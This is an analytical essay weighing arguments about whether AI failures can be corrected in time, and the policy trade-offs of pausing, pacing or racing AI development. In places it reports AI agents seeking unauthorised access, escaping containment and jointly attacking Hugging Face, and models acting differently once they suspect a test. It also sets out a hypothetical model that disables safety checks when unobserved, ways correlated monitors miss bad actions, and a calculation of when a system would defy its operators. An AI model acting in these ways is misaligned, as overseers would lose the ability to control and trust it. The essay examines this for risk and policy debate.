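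Neither reading requires an AI that wants to escape human control. In the incidents, agents sought access that nobody had given them because it seemed useful for a task, which supports the early steps of Russell's argument. The incidents give much less support to the step about resisting correction, since Mythos 5 mostly stood down when researchers told it plainly that its target was real. The evidence of resistance would be stronger if an agent hid its actions from the people in charge, or blocked a shutdown after clear orders to accept it, in several unrelated kinds of work.

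If increasingly capable models stayed within clear limits when offered a tempting way around them, that would be evidence against the idea that a smarter system would resist control. Anthropic's newer models did behave better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the reason. It may be better training, or the models may have recognised that they were in a test. In Anthropic's reconstruction, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. To distinguish between these explanations, testers would need a sealed environment that the model can't tell from real work, which gets harder to build as models improve. They could also look at records of ordinary work, where a model has less reason to suspect a test. Anthropic searched about 481 million records and found no further case as serious as its four,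 but many of those records came from tests and training.

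## Whether failures could be corrected in time

In *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, LeCun predicts that AI systems will sometimes do something unexpected because a guardrail was wrong, and that people will then correct it. He calls it "ridiculous" to think that a slight mistake would kill everyone. He again compares this process to the decades of refinement that made jet engines reliable. He still held this view in October 2026, when, according to 박, he said in Seoul that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets.

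LeCun's confidence that engineers can repair AI systems once they have a design depends on three conditions. People have to notice a failure and trace its cause, they have to still be able to make the repair, and they have to finish it before the same fault does much greater damage. Aviation usually meets these conditions because a crash is hard to miss, kills at most several hundred people, and leaves thousands of other aircraft intact.

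### What safe flying cost

Flying was deadly at first but became much safer. Wittasek (2026), in *The Car Was Sold as Freedom. AI Was Sold With a Warning*, reports that 32 of the roughly 230 pilots in the first airmail service were killed, about one in seven. Arnold Barnett of MIT and a colleague calculated that passenger deaths on airlines worldwide fell from one per 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977 to one per 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022, about a 39-fold drop.

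When LeCun used the jet comparison in his 2023 interview, TIME's editors added a note that thousands of passengers had died in this process of trial and error. "Thousands" is a low estimate, since crashes killed more than a thousand people in a typical year of the 1970s.

The Comet, built by the British company de Havilland, was the first jet airliner to carry paying passengers, in May 1952. On 10 January 1954 one broke up in the air near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline, BOAC, stopped flying its Comets while engineers looked for the cause. They could not find it, but they suspected a fire and modified the aircraft to guard against that and several other possible causes. Flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people.

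Britain then withdrew the Comet's certificate of airworthiness. Government scientists at Farnborough put a whole Comet in a tank and pumped water in and out of the cabin to imitate the change in pressure on each flight. The metal weakened each time the cabin stretched. After the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, the cabin burst from a crack that had started at the corner of a window.

De Havilland had tested the Comet's cabin for metal fatigue. A test section survived about 18,000 cycles of pressure, yet the two aircraft that crashed in 1954 had made only about 1,300 and 900 flights. The engineers had earlier put the same section under much higher pressure, which accidentally strengthened the metal where cracks would begin. As a result, it lasted longer than the cabins the airlines flew. A redesigned Comet entered service in 1958.

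LeCun is right that engineers solved the Comet's problem and that other manufacturers learned from it. But the engineers' first repair fixed the wrong thing, and 56 people died in the two crashes. The engineers had wreckage to examine and a spare aircraft to destroy in testing, and they could ground every Comet.

The Boeing 737 MAX is a closer comparison with AI, because the fault was in software that every plane of that model carried. If a single sensor gave a false reading that the nose was too high, the software repeatedly pushed it down. This happened to a Lion Air crew on 28 October 2018, who switched the system off with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit and landed safely. The next day a different crew took off in the same plane, had the same fault and crashed, killing 189 people. The American regulator then estimated that without a fix the fault could cause about fifteen more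 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and a second one crashed in Ethiopia less than five months after the first, killing 157 people.

### One attempt at the dangerous level

Yudkowsky and Soares do not deny that engineers learn from failure. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* they argue that this kind of learning will stop working at the point where people need it most:

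1. Researchers can safely test their methods only on AI that is too weak to take control from people.
2. If AI keeps improving, some system will eventually be strong enough to succeed if it tries.
3. That system will be in a situation that no earlier one faced, so methods that worked before may fail.
4. If they do fail, people will no longer be able to correct the mistake.

The methods therefore have to work the first time they are used on a system that could take over. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe. Engineers can test the probe on the ground for as long as they like, but they can't retrieve it if a valve sticks on the way to Mars.

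LeCun described a cruder version of this argument to TIME, in which someone turns on a slightly faulty superintelligence and it immediately takes over, and he dismissed it with his comparison to an untested jet. That misses the point, because Yudkowsky and Soares assume that companies will test extensively but doubt that any test can include the decisive condition, a real chance for the AI to succeed in taking over. De Havilland's test section was poor evidence for a similar reason, but the company got another attempt.

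Paul Christiano had answered an earlier version of the argument in 2022. He agreed that people get only one attempt with the first system able to take over, but argued that they can learn useful things before then. Researchers can, for example, train a small model to deceive them and see which methods detect the deception. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that researchers can learn from such experiments, but expect too many things to change at once for the lessons to carry over reliably to a system able to take over.

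Clara Collier, editor of the magazine Asterisk, objected in a 2025 review that the book needs AI to make a sudden leap in ability and barely argues for one. If each system is only slightly more capable than the last, she argued, researchers can adjust their methods as they go. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied that the argument does not need a leap, because small steps eventually cross the line too, and the first system to cross it has an option its predecessors lacked.

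A simple calculation shows how gradual progress could still produce a sudden change in behaviour. Suppose a system pursues a goal and has a chance *q* of success if it defies its operators. Success is worth 1 to it, and failure costs it 4 because they shut it down. It will defy them only if

q × 1 > (1 − q) × 4

which means only if *q* is above 80 per cent. As its abilities grow, *q* might rise smoothly from 10 to 79 per cent over several years, and its operators would see perfect behaviour the whole time.

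This result depends on the system being calculating and patient. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 behaved very differently, taking large risks for no gain and leaving a full record on a message board. Christiano's experiments and Collier's small steps are quite useful while AI misbehaves this clumsily, but they would be much less useful with a system that had learned to wait.

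Leike has another answer, which is to have AI do much of the alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in the book that any AI able to solve the problem would be too dangerous to trust. That is too simple, at least for research in general. By METR's account, AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic considerably, and it is not capable of taking over. Evidently, AI can be capable enough to be useful and still be containable. Such AI may not be able to solve the hardest alignment problems, and if it can, people may struggle to check its answers.

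### A fault in a million copies

Optimists expect failures to stay small enough to repair because they think AI will progress gradually, other AI systems can check a bad one, and institutions will adopt AI slowly.

Suppose a company runs a million copies of one model as agents for banks, hospitals, software firms and power companies. Through training, the model has learned to switch off any safety check that stops it from finishing a task if it predicts that nobody will notice.

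Copies of a model have identical weights, so they may react identically to the same event at the same moment, whereas two Comet airliners with the same weakness cracked after different numbers of flights. Ordinary software already fails this way. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but people had to repair many of the machines by hand, which took days. Those crashes were at least obvious, while the agents in the imaginary case would carry on working and look normal.

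### Gradual progress

LeCun told Fridman that the arrival of human-level AI is "not going to be an event". He said again in Seoul that AI advances gradually and in many fields, so no all-powerful system can suddenly appear.

In the imaginary case, this means earlier models probably had a milder form of the habit and somebody caught it. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) argues that the incidents of 2026 fit that pattern. The public learned about rogue agents while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done. This is evidence that warnings come gradually, though it leaves out any incident that nobody has noticed. The early warning also depended partly on the agents' incompetence, which better models may not share.

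Gradual progress must also be slow enough for companies to fix faults in one model before releasing the next. If a company needs nine months to find, explain and fix a fault, and releases a new model every twelve, the fix will be ready for the next one. If it releases one every three months, at least two more models will have the fault.

Ajeya Cotra worries that AI progress could look gradual to a company and sudden to everyone else. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), she and Narayanan discuss a future in which companies use their best AI almost entirely to develop better AI, so the rest of the world has little experience of such systems until very capable ones arrive. Narayanan expected the effects outside the companies to be gradual whatever happened inside them. But he said his views would change substantially if AI inside the companies were rapidly taking over the work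 of team leaders, making purchasing decisions and moving large sums of money.

METR's findings at Anthropic supply some of that evidence, though they do not show AI running the company's finances.

### Good AI against bad

LeCun's second protection is "my smart AI police against your rogue AI". He expects many groups to build capable systems, some of them safe. He doubts that anyone can stay far ahead because ideas spread so fast, and points out that others reproduced AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, within three months. If a hostile AI became very persuasive, he thinks it would still have to get past each person's own AI assistant, which would block it as a spam filter blocks junk mail.

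AI systems used to police other AIs would be of little use if they were copies of the same model, because they would share blind spots. Suppose each monitor misses 10 per cent of bad actions. If three monitors made independent mistakes, only 0.1 per cent of bad actions would get past all three. But if half of each monitor's misses came from a shared blind spot, about 5 per cent would get past all three, and adding more monitors would barely help.

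In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor recognise the danger of relying on one model. They recall the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s because so many computers ran the same software. They want many competing models, so that no single flaw affects everyone. If a million agents were divided equally among five unrelated models, a flaw in one model would affect only 200,000 of them. The models might not be so unrelated, however, because companies train them on much the same text and copy one another's methods.

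Cotra raises the more troubling possibility that misaligned systems might work together instead of policing one another. The agents that cooperated against Hugging Face were all trained by the same company, so their case doesn't show that a rival's model would have done the same, but it makes cooperation between copies hard to dismiss.

Defenders do have some advantages. Narayanan and Kapoor note that defenders can inspect their own systems, search them for weaknesses before an attacker does, and use simple, reliable programs to supervise more capable ones. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026) gives the example of automated tools that look for software flaws. These tools have far outperformed unaided people for years, anyone can download them, and they have become a standard part of defence.

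The same essay acknowledges that such transitions were painful. For a while, fifteen-year-olds could knock major shopping sites and search engines offline. Schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended, and the essay concedes that governments have done little about it. So even when a good defence is available to everyone, a hospital with two IT staff can still go without it.

### Institutions as a brake

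The 2025 essay's most distinctive claim is that institutions slow AI down. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing a method from building products and deciding to use them. They expect AI's large economic effects to take decades, as electricity's did. Electric power did little for American productivity for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison's first power station opened, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and how people worked in them.

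"AI as Normal Technology" argues that AI will be adopted most slowly where mistakes are most dangerous. One of its examples is a program from the medical software company Epic that was supposed to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis. Such failures make hospitals cautious about the next program.

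This caution is also their answer to the fear that a powerful AI will cause a disaster by pursuing a badly worded goal. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would switch it off and redesign it. They argue that a system has to prove itself in small jobs before anyone gives it important ones, so one that lacked common sense would never be given an important job.

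A power company that followed this advice would start the agents from the imaginary case on office work. If they switched off minor checks there, the company would find out before letting them work on the grid. The plan works less well if the agents switch off checks only when a task matters more or supervision is lighter, since moving them to the grid may change both.

Slow adoption does not protect against harm that happens before adoption. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems during testing, when no customer had chosen to rely on them for that work. Kapoor and Narayanan now say that they paid too little attention to the dangers of developing and evaluating AI, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how uneven AI's abilities would be, and so how quickly it could become good at hacking. They had conceded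 in May that criminals can use AI without waiting for organisations to adopt it.

These concessions are substantial, but Kapoor and Narayanan still think their framework has held up. They see the incidents mainly as security failures, and believe that better methods of control can keep pace with AI if companies and governments invest in them.

Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor want them to concede more. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI would spread slowly and that control is enough without alignment. *AI is not normal technology* allows that they are probably closer to right than wrong about the job market in 2035, but argues that this is the wrong question about the technology. Cotra argued in 2025 that the most cautious organisations determine when AI will be everywhere, but that the first disaster could come from the least cautious user.

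### When a small failure is a warning

Whether the company would get a useful warning about its million agents depends on what triggers the habit.

| When the agents switch off a check | What the company sees beforehand | How it could find out in time |
|---|---|---|
| At random, on a tiny share of tasks | Occasional small failures | Count them and investigate |
| In a situation that has not yet arisen | Nothing | Create that situation in a test |
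| When they expect to get away with it | Good behaviour | Look inside the model, or convince it that nobody is watching |

Random failures are the easiest to catch. If the habit shows up on one task in a million and each agent does ten tasks a day, the company will have about ten failures a day to study. LeCun's method suits this case well because so many copies expose rare faults much sooner than a small fleet of aircraft would.

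The same statistics can mislead in the other two cases. If the agents pass a million tests without a failure, the company can be 95 per cent confident that they fail on fewer than about three tasks in a million. That figure holds only for tasks like those in the tests, so it doesn't cover a market crash that makes every bank's agents hit the same safety check on the same afternoon.

Narayanan told Cotra that if people get no early warning, it will most likely be because they did not measure the right things. She asked him to imagine that the first proper trial found AI could already guide teenagers through making smallpox. He hoped regular testing would show the danger approaching long before that, which is reasonable for an ability testers know to look for. Testing is much harder when a system has a reason to hide what it can do or can tell that it is being tested.

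A large failure may also take time, which would give people more chances to intervene. *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay based on safety engineer Nancy Leveson's work, treats loss of control as a process that can reinforce itself. In a hypothetical case, AI agents might first switch off a few checks. Staff would then see fewer alarms, trust the agents more and give them wider access. An alert manager could stop this at several points. But the drop in alarms would look like success, so staff would need another way to learn that the checks were off.

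## The costs of delay and of disaster, and the policies that follow

If people can't count on correcting a serious AI failure in time, they have to decide how much progress to give up to make such a failure less likely. Andreessen worries that they will slow down a technology that would have been safe and wait longer than necessary for its cures and wealth, while Leike worries that they will rush one that turns out to be dangerous.

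Andreessen claims that slowing AI will lead to deaths it could have prevented. About 170,000 people die every day, according to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), or about 62 million a year. On the very generous assumption that superintelligence would end all those deaths on the day it arrived, a one-year delay would lead to 62 million deaths. Extinction would kill about 8.3 billion people, so the delay would still save more lives than it lost if it cut the chance of extinction by more than three-quarters of a percentage point. If AI prevented only a tenth of deaths at first, a cut of less than a tenth of a point would be enough.

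People who favour precaution add that extinction is permanent, while a society that has waited too long can always start again. But the people who die during the wait cannot be brought back, and a temporary halt can become permanent. The calculation favours delay only if it makes AI safer. If nobody learns anything about controlling AI during a year's delay, people die without any reduction in risk.

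### Jones's model of growth and extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones studies the same trade-off in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023). In his simplest model, AI raises consumption per person by *g* a year, and each year of using it carries a risk δ of human extinction. Society chooses only how long to run the AI. If people survive, they keep the consumption level they have reached.

One more year of AI raises consumption by *g*, but it also brings a chance δ of losing everything. Jones measures that loss by *v*, the value of a year of life expressed in years of consumption. Running the AI is worthwhile as long as δ × *v* is less than *g*, so society should stop when

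v = g/δ

Economists typically value the remaining life of a 40-year-old American at about $10 million. Spread over forty years, that is $250,000 a year, or roughly six times the average American's yearly consumption of $40,000. The ratio *v* therefore starts at about 6 and rises as people get richer.

Jones sets *g* at 10 per cent, five times the usual American growth rate. If δ is 1 per cent, g/δ is 10, and society should run the AI until *v* has risen from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people, which economists call risk aversion. If *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's level, and being dead counts as zero, two common assumptions about well-being are

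logarithmic utility: well-being = 6 + ln c

risk aversion of 2: well-being = 7 − 1/c

With logarithmic utility, *v* equals well-being, so ln *c* has to rise by 4, which means consumption has to grow about 55-fold. With consumption growing at 10 per cent a year, this takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction in that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 per cent. With risk aversion of 2, *v* equals 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is only 57 per cent higher than today.

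| Risk aversion | Extinction risk per year | Years of AI | Growth in consumption | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 1% | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 1% | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |
| 1, 2 or 3 | 2% | 0 | None | None |

The results differ so much because the second formula has a ceiling. Even infinite consumption would raise well-being only from 6 to 7, while extinction would take away all 6, so it makes no sense to risk much for more wealth. Under logarithmic utility, which has no ceiling, a 55-fold rise in consumption lifts well-being to 10, and a two-thirds chance of 10 is worth 6.7 on average, more than a certain 6.

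The last row shows how much the result depends on δ. At 2 per cent, g/δ is 5, which is below the starting value of 6, so society should not run the AI at all. Society should run it only if δ is below about 1.7 per cent a year. Jones calls his two values for the risk "completely made up", and nobody else can measure it well enough to say whether it is above or below 1.7 per cent.

Logarithmic utility also implies that if the extinction risk were only 0.5 per cent a year, society should run the AI for 140 years and accept a 50 per cent chance of extinction. If AI could bring infinite consumption at once, any risk short of certain extinction would be worth taking. Jones finds this "unappealing", which is a good reason to prefer the more cautious versions. He calculates that with risk aversion of 2, even instant infinite consumption would justify a one-off extinction risk of no more than about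 7 per cent.

In Jones's calculations, the acceptable risk is much higher if AI also helps people live longer. If it halves the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the highest acceptable one-off risk rises from about 5 per cent to 29 per cent, assuming risk aversion of 2 and growth of 10 per cent. This is because extra consumption is worth less the more people already have, but a second century of life is worth as much as the first in his model, apart from the discount he applies to everything in the future.

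People who care more about the distant future accept less risk if AI only makes people richer. In Jones's example of instant infinite wealth, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7 to 3 per cent. But if AI also doubles life expectancy, giving the future more weight raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 per cent, because future generations would live longer too.

Jones admits that he leaves out some important considerations. His model treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, although many people think the risk of extinction is worse. It also leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. In *‘The AI Dilemma’*, Houlden (2024) extended the model to include pauses and, after correcting an error in the code, found that some delay was best under certain assumptions.

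### Bostrom's case for a fast approach and a short pause

Bostrom's 2026 paper surprised some readers, given his earlier warnings. He argues that building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease than like Russian roulette. He considers only the interests of people alive today, all of whom will die without some great medical advance.

Suppose they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence led to treatments that kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Given a choice between launching it now, with a risk *x* that everyone dies, and never launching it, they would gain life expectancy if

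(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below 97 per cent. Most of that startling figure comes from the 1,400 years. If the treatments added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent.

People can also launch an AI system later, when it may be safer. Bostrom therefore also assumes that safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, while people keep dying of ordinary causes. The table applies his formula to a system that would have a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone if people launched it today.

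| Share of the remaining risk removed each year | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

The longest delays make sense when safety research is slow but still reduces the risk enough to justify the wait. If research is very productive, a short delay is enough. If it achieves almost nothing, waiting only means that more people die before advanced AI arrives.

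Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after the first system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then test the system itself and use it to help them. He therefore favours moving quickly until that point and then pausing for months or a few years before full release, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". LeCun would probably approve of studying the actual system. But Bostrom's plan depends on developers keeping the system contained while they study it, and OpenAI's agents escaped containment during that kind of testing.

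The best launch date also differs from person to person. Bostrom notes that someone who is old, ill or poor has less to lose from an early launch than someone young and comfortable. Jones finds that poorer people should be more willing to gamble, because extra consumption is worth more to them.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who wants AI development to stop, reads the paper as a case for acceleration and calls that position abhorrent in *Full speed ahead*. But in a preface to the online version, Bostrom asks readers not to fixate on the numbers and says that deciding the best date would require weighing other important considerations. The most important is future generations, who would never live if humanity went extinct. Bostrom argued in 2003 that if future generations count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it makes extinction less likely.

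The surgery comparison also leaves out consent. A heart patient can refuse an operation, but nobody could opt out of a superintelligence that a company decided to launch.

### Whether a p(doom) means anything

All these calculations need an estimate of the risk, and Pinker objects that p(doom) figures carry no real information. He cites Alexander's estimates of a one in five to one in three chance that AI will wipe out humanity, while LeCun put his own p(doom) below 1 per cent in 2023, according to the references in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). There are no past cases of superintelligence from which to estimate the risk, whereas an insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from thousands of past fires. The figures may also describe different events, because some people mean extinction and others include lesser disasters, and many don't give a date.

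The usual reply is that people who act without a numerical estimate still assume that the number is above or below some threshold. For instance, someone who opposes a one-year delay because it would lead to 62 million deaths must believe that the delay would reduce the chance of extinction by less than three-quarters of a percentage point. Someone who supports the delay on the same reasoning must believe the reduction would be larger.

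This reply shows that nobody can avoid the judgement, but it doesn't make the published numbers more reliable. LeCun's "below 1 per cent", for example, could mean an expected loss of about 75 million lives, more than die in a year from all causes, if he meant 0.9 per cent, or about 8,000 if he meant one in a million. Pinker's defenders can add that if people may invent the probability, a large enough disaster makes almost any precaution look worthwhile. They are right that an estimate needs evidence, such as how AI systems behave in tests, and can't rest on a person's confidence instead.

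Amodei objects to such figures for a different reason. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, since the danger depends on how companies build it and how governments respond. A policy decision therefore requires estimates of the risk both with and without the policy. Someone with a p(doom) of 30 per cent could reasonably oppose a ban that would not lower it, while someone with a p(doom) of 2 per cent could support a cheap test that would lower it to 1 per cent.

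### What each policy takes for granted

| Policy | What must be true of the danger | What must be true of the people involved |
|---|---|---|
| A treaty against superintelligence | It is very high, and research will not reduce it soon | Governments can catch cheats, and can end the ban when it is safe to do so |
| Pacing | It is serious, but a year or two of work would reduce it greatly | Companies comply, and rivals do not overtake them |
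| Racing ahead to be safe | It is serious, but a short lead gives enough time to deal with it | The leaders really are more careful, and they stop in time |
| Open release | It is low, or defenders can cope with it | Letting a few companies control AI would be worse |
| Leaving safety to the companies | The companies can manage it | Competition does not push them into taking risks |

### A treaty against superintelligence

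The political scientist Francis Fukuyama promoted a treaty against superintelligence in June 2026. LeCun rejected the idea, which fits his views on timing and control.

Yudkowsky and Soares want the strictest policy. As Bostrom describes it, governments would indefinitely ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it and research into better algorithms. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want humanity to build superintelligence eventually, but only after a very long delay.

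Bostrom's model supports an indefinite ban if an AI system is almost certain to kill everyone and research can't make it safer. But if the risk is 50 per cent and research still can't reduce it, the best choice in the model is to launch at once. People who think the risk is high but far from certain therefore need another reason to support an indefinite ban, and the obvious one is concern for future generations.

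He also lists ways a ban could make matters worse. Some countries might continue in secret, or go to war over accusations of cheating. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the ban, so AI might advance suddenly when the ban ended. Enforcement would require powerful surveillance that governments could use for other purposes, and a ban that worked everywhere might never end.

A narrower agreement would avoid some of these problems. Bostrom suggests that if the United States and China were equally advanced when dangerous systems were close to being built, they could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest AI data centres were idle. It is much easier to check whether a data centre is running than to find out what a researcher is thinking about. But the agreement would work only while dangerous AI needs enormous data centres, and a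 pause of a few months would not satisfy anyone who expects the control problem to take decades to solve.

### Amodei's pacing proposals

Amodei used to oppose slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, he writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. He compares studying the alignment of that period's models to trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers now have something to study. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger.

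He says he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worries that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

His September plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access as its employees. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for the others.
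2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can check what the other is doing. The United States keeps its controls on chip exports to China in the meantime.

At the end of November he proposed a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing at the frontier. He still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he doesn't want authoritarian states to develop the technology first and believes companies can make it safe.

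The speed limit is the most specific part. According to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), the law would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait of its own and has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

Häggström had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver should stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he revises the 50 to 85. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that AI is six generations from the dangerous level. A 14-day wait for each generation would add only 12 weeks in total. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two Amodei wants. The real delay would be shorter,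 though, because researchers could keep working with the previous model while they waited.

Whether a year or two is enough depends on how much safety research can achieve in that time. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) treats this as the central unknown in an economic model of pacing. Gan separates the danger of running a powerful AI model from the danger of training a stronger one. Slowing down doesn't reduce the danger from training, since a company that makes the same advances takes the same new risks. It increases the danger from running models, because the company runs dangerous ones for longer. Pacing therefore helps only if the company uses the time to make its models safer.

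Gan tests this on a scenario based on the AI Futures Project's judgements. In it, AI takes 18 months to go from fully automating programming to beating top experts at virtually everything, with a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible loss of control. A regulator wants to keep the monthly danger close to 1 per cent and to delay progress by no more than a year, so that rivals don't catch up. Without protection, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous.

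In one plan, the company first puts all its computing power into safety research and then follows its original development schedule about a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so it can keep to that schedule with an eighth of its chips instead of half, and it uses the rest for more safety research. Even if research is only just productive enough for the plan to work, the risk falls from 75 to 8 per cent. But customers get no service for two years, and over five years they lose 13 per cent of the service's value. If research is as productive as the scenario assumes, a different plan reduces that loss to about 4 per cent.

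No plan can keep both of the regulator's promises, low danger and a short delay, if research is less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes. Nobody has measured how productive it is, so the two promises might be impossible to keep if they were written into law. Amodei's claim that a year or two would greatly reduce the risk is plausible, but he has no measurement to support it.

The AI Futures Project suggests four ways to control how fast an AI company advances: a temporary pause, minimum shares of computing power reserved for customers and for published safety research, a rule that companies do their AI research with models nine months old, and a monthly risk limit enforced by outside assessors. The first three are easier to check than the fourth, because the fourth requires assessors to estimate a danger that experts disagree about.

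Reactions to Amodei's proposals have been mixed. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Musk responded favourably in September. Karpf accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself, especially when led by the company that is winning. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception for the proposals outside Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, without really arguing for it. This is a serious gap because Amodei's rejection of a longer pause rests partly on that belief.

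### Racing ahead to be safe

Buterin argues against "plan C", in which careful companies race ahead to gain time to make one system safe. Alexander defended the plan in a post arguing against what he calls "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" (SURA). Under SURA, people who think their AI company is being reckless should resign and explain their fears to the press and to governments, much as Coxon did.

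Buterin objects on moral grounds. He thinks people should treat others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same, a principle he learned partly from Alexander's earlier essays. In those essays, Alexander praised methods such as honest debate, which work better for people who are right than for people who are wrong. Racing ahead fails that test because every company and country can consider itself the careful one, and if they all act on that belief, they race faster.

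Alexander could give the usual reply that someone less careful would otherwise get there first. This is a fair answer if the company is more careful and its lead is long enough to use. Bostrom sees some merit in a leader spending its lead on safety, since this needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he also writes that the current leader, whoever it is, is a few months ahead. In Gan's scenario, a company that put all its computing power into safety research would need almost three months to halve the danger, so a three-month lead would achieve little against a system 57 times too dangerous.

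Amodei calls his own strategy a "Race to the Top". Anthropic tries to make safety a selling point so that competitors copy its practices. He denies that this means hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, but concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Buterin's objection applies to that acceleration, whatever Anthropic intends.

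### Open release

A company that releases an open model publishes its weights, so anyone can download, run and change it. Buterin sympathises with the laboratories in China and elsewhere that do this. He argues that if AI will be as important as the industrial revolution but won't destroy the world, it is natural to want everyone to share it, rather than let a small group in one country decide who gets the best of it. LeCun's hope that many groups' good AI systems will defeat the bad ones also depends on wide access.

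The argument is strong as long as the danger is moderate. But a company can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, and users can retrain an open model to remove its safeguards. Publishing a dangerous model is therefore irreversible, while keeping a safe one closed for six months only delays its release. That is a good reason to test a model thoroughly before releasing it, but not to keep every model closed forever.

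Open release also makes pacing harder. If open models trail the best closed ones by less than a year, a one-year halt at the leading companies would let the open models catch up. Parekh reports that Amodei and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, have disagreed all year about China and open models.

### The US administration's response

President Trump has called warnings of AI doom a hoax and rejected new federal rules, according to Stan's *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (2026). His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in October that people at the AI labs must take responsibility for the risks. When an interviewer mentioned executives who ask for regulation, he answered, "Well, then they should slow down." David Sacks had made a similar argument in September. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* quotes him as saying,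 "I think this is becoming a panic".

Bessent has a point, because no law stops a worried company from slowing down. But suppose two companies would both rather wait than race, and each expects to lose its business if it waits alone. Each will race, although both would accept a rule that made them wait together. The law may also keep them from agreeing privately to wait, since Amodei warns that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult without government support.

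Bessent also said that the United States "cannot lose our lead to the Chinese", whose models he described as 80 or 90 per cent as powerful as American ones and without guardrails. This is the administration's best argument against slowing down alone. However, it assumes that the country that wins the race will be able to control what it has built, since winning wouldn't protect it otherwise.

The administration has been less hands-off in practice. In June 2026 it let companies and government agencies use Anthropic's Mythos model after first blocking access. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said he had determined that "appropriate safeguards are in place" (Zimmermann, 2026, *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block*). So the government has already held back a model it considered risky, without the general rules that Amodei wants. In September the White House issued an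 accord of voluntary commitments that, Amodei writes, recommends steps similar to his proposal for outside evaluators.

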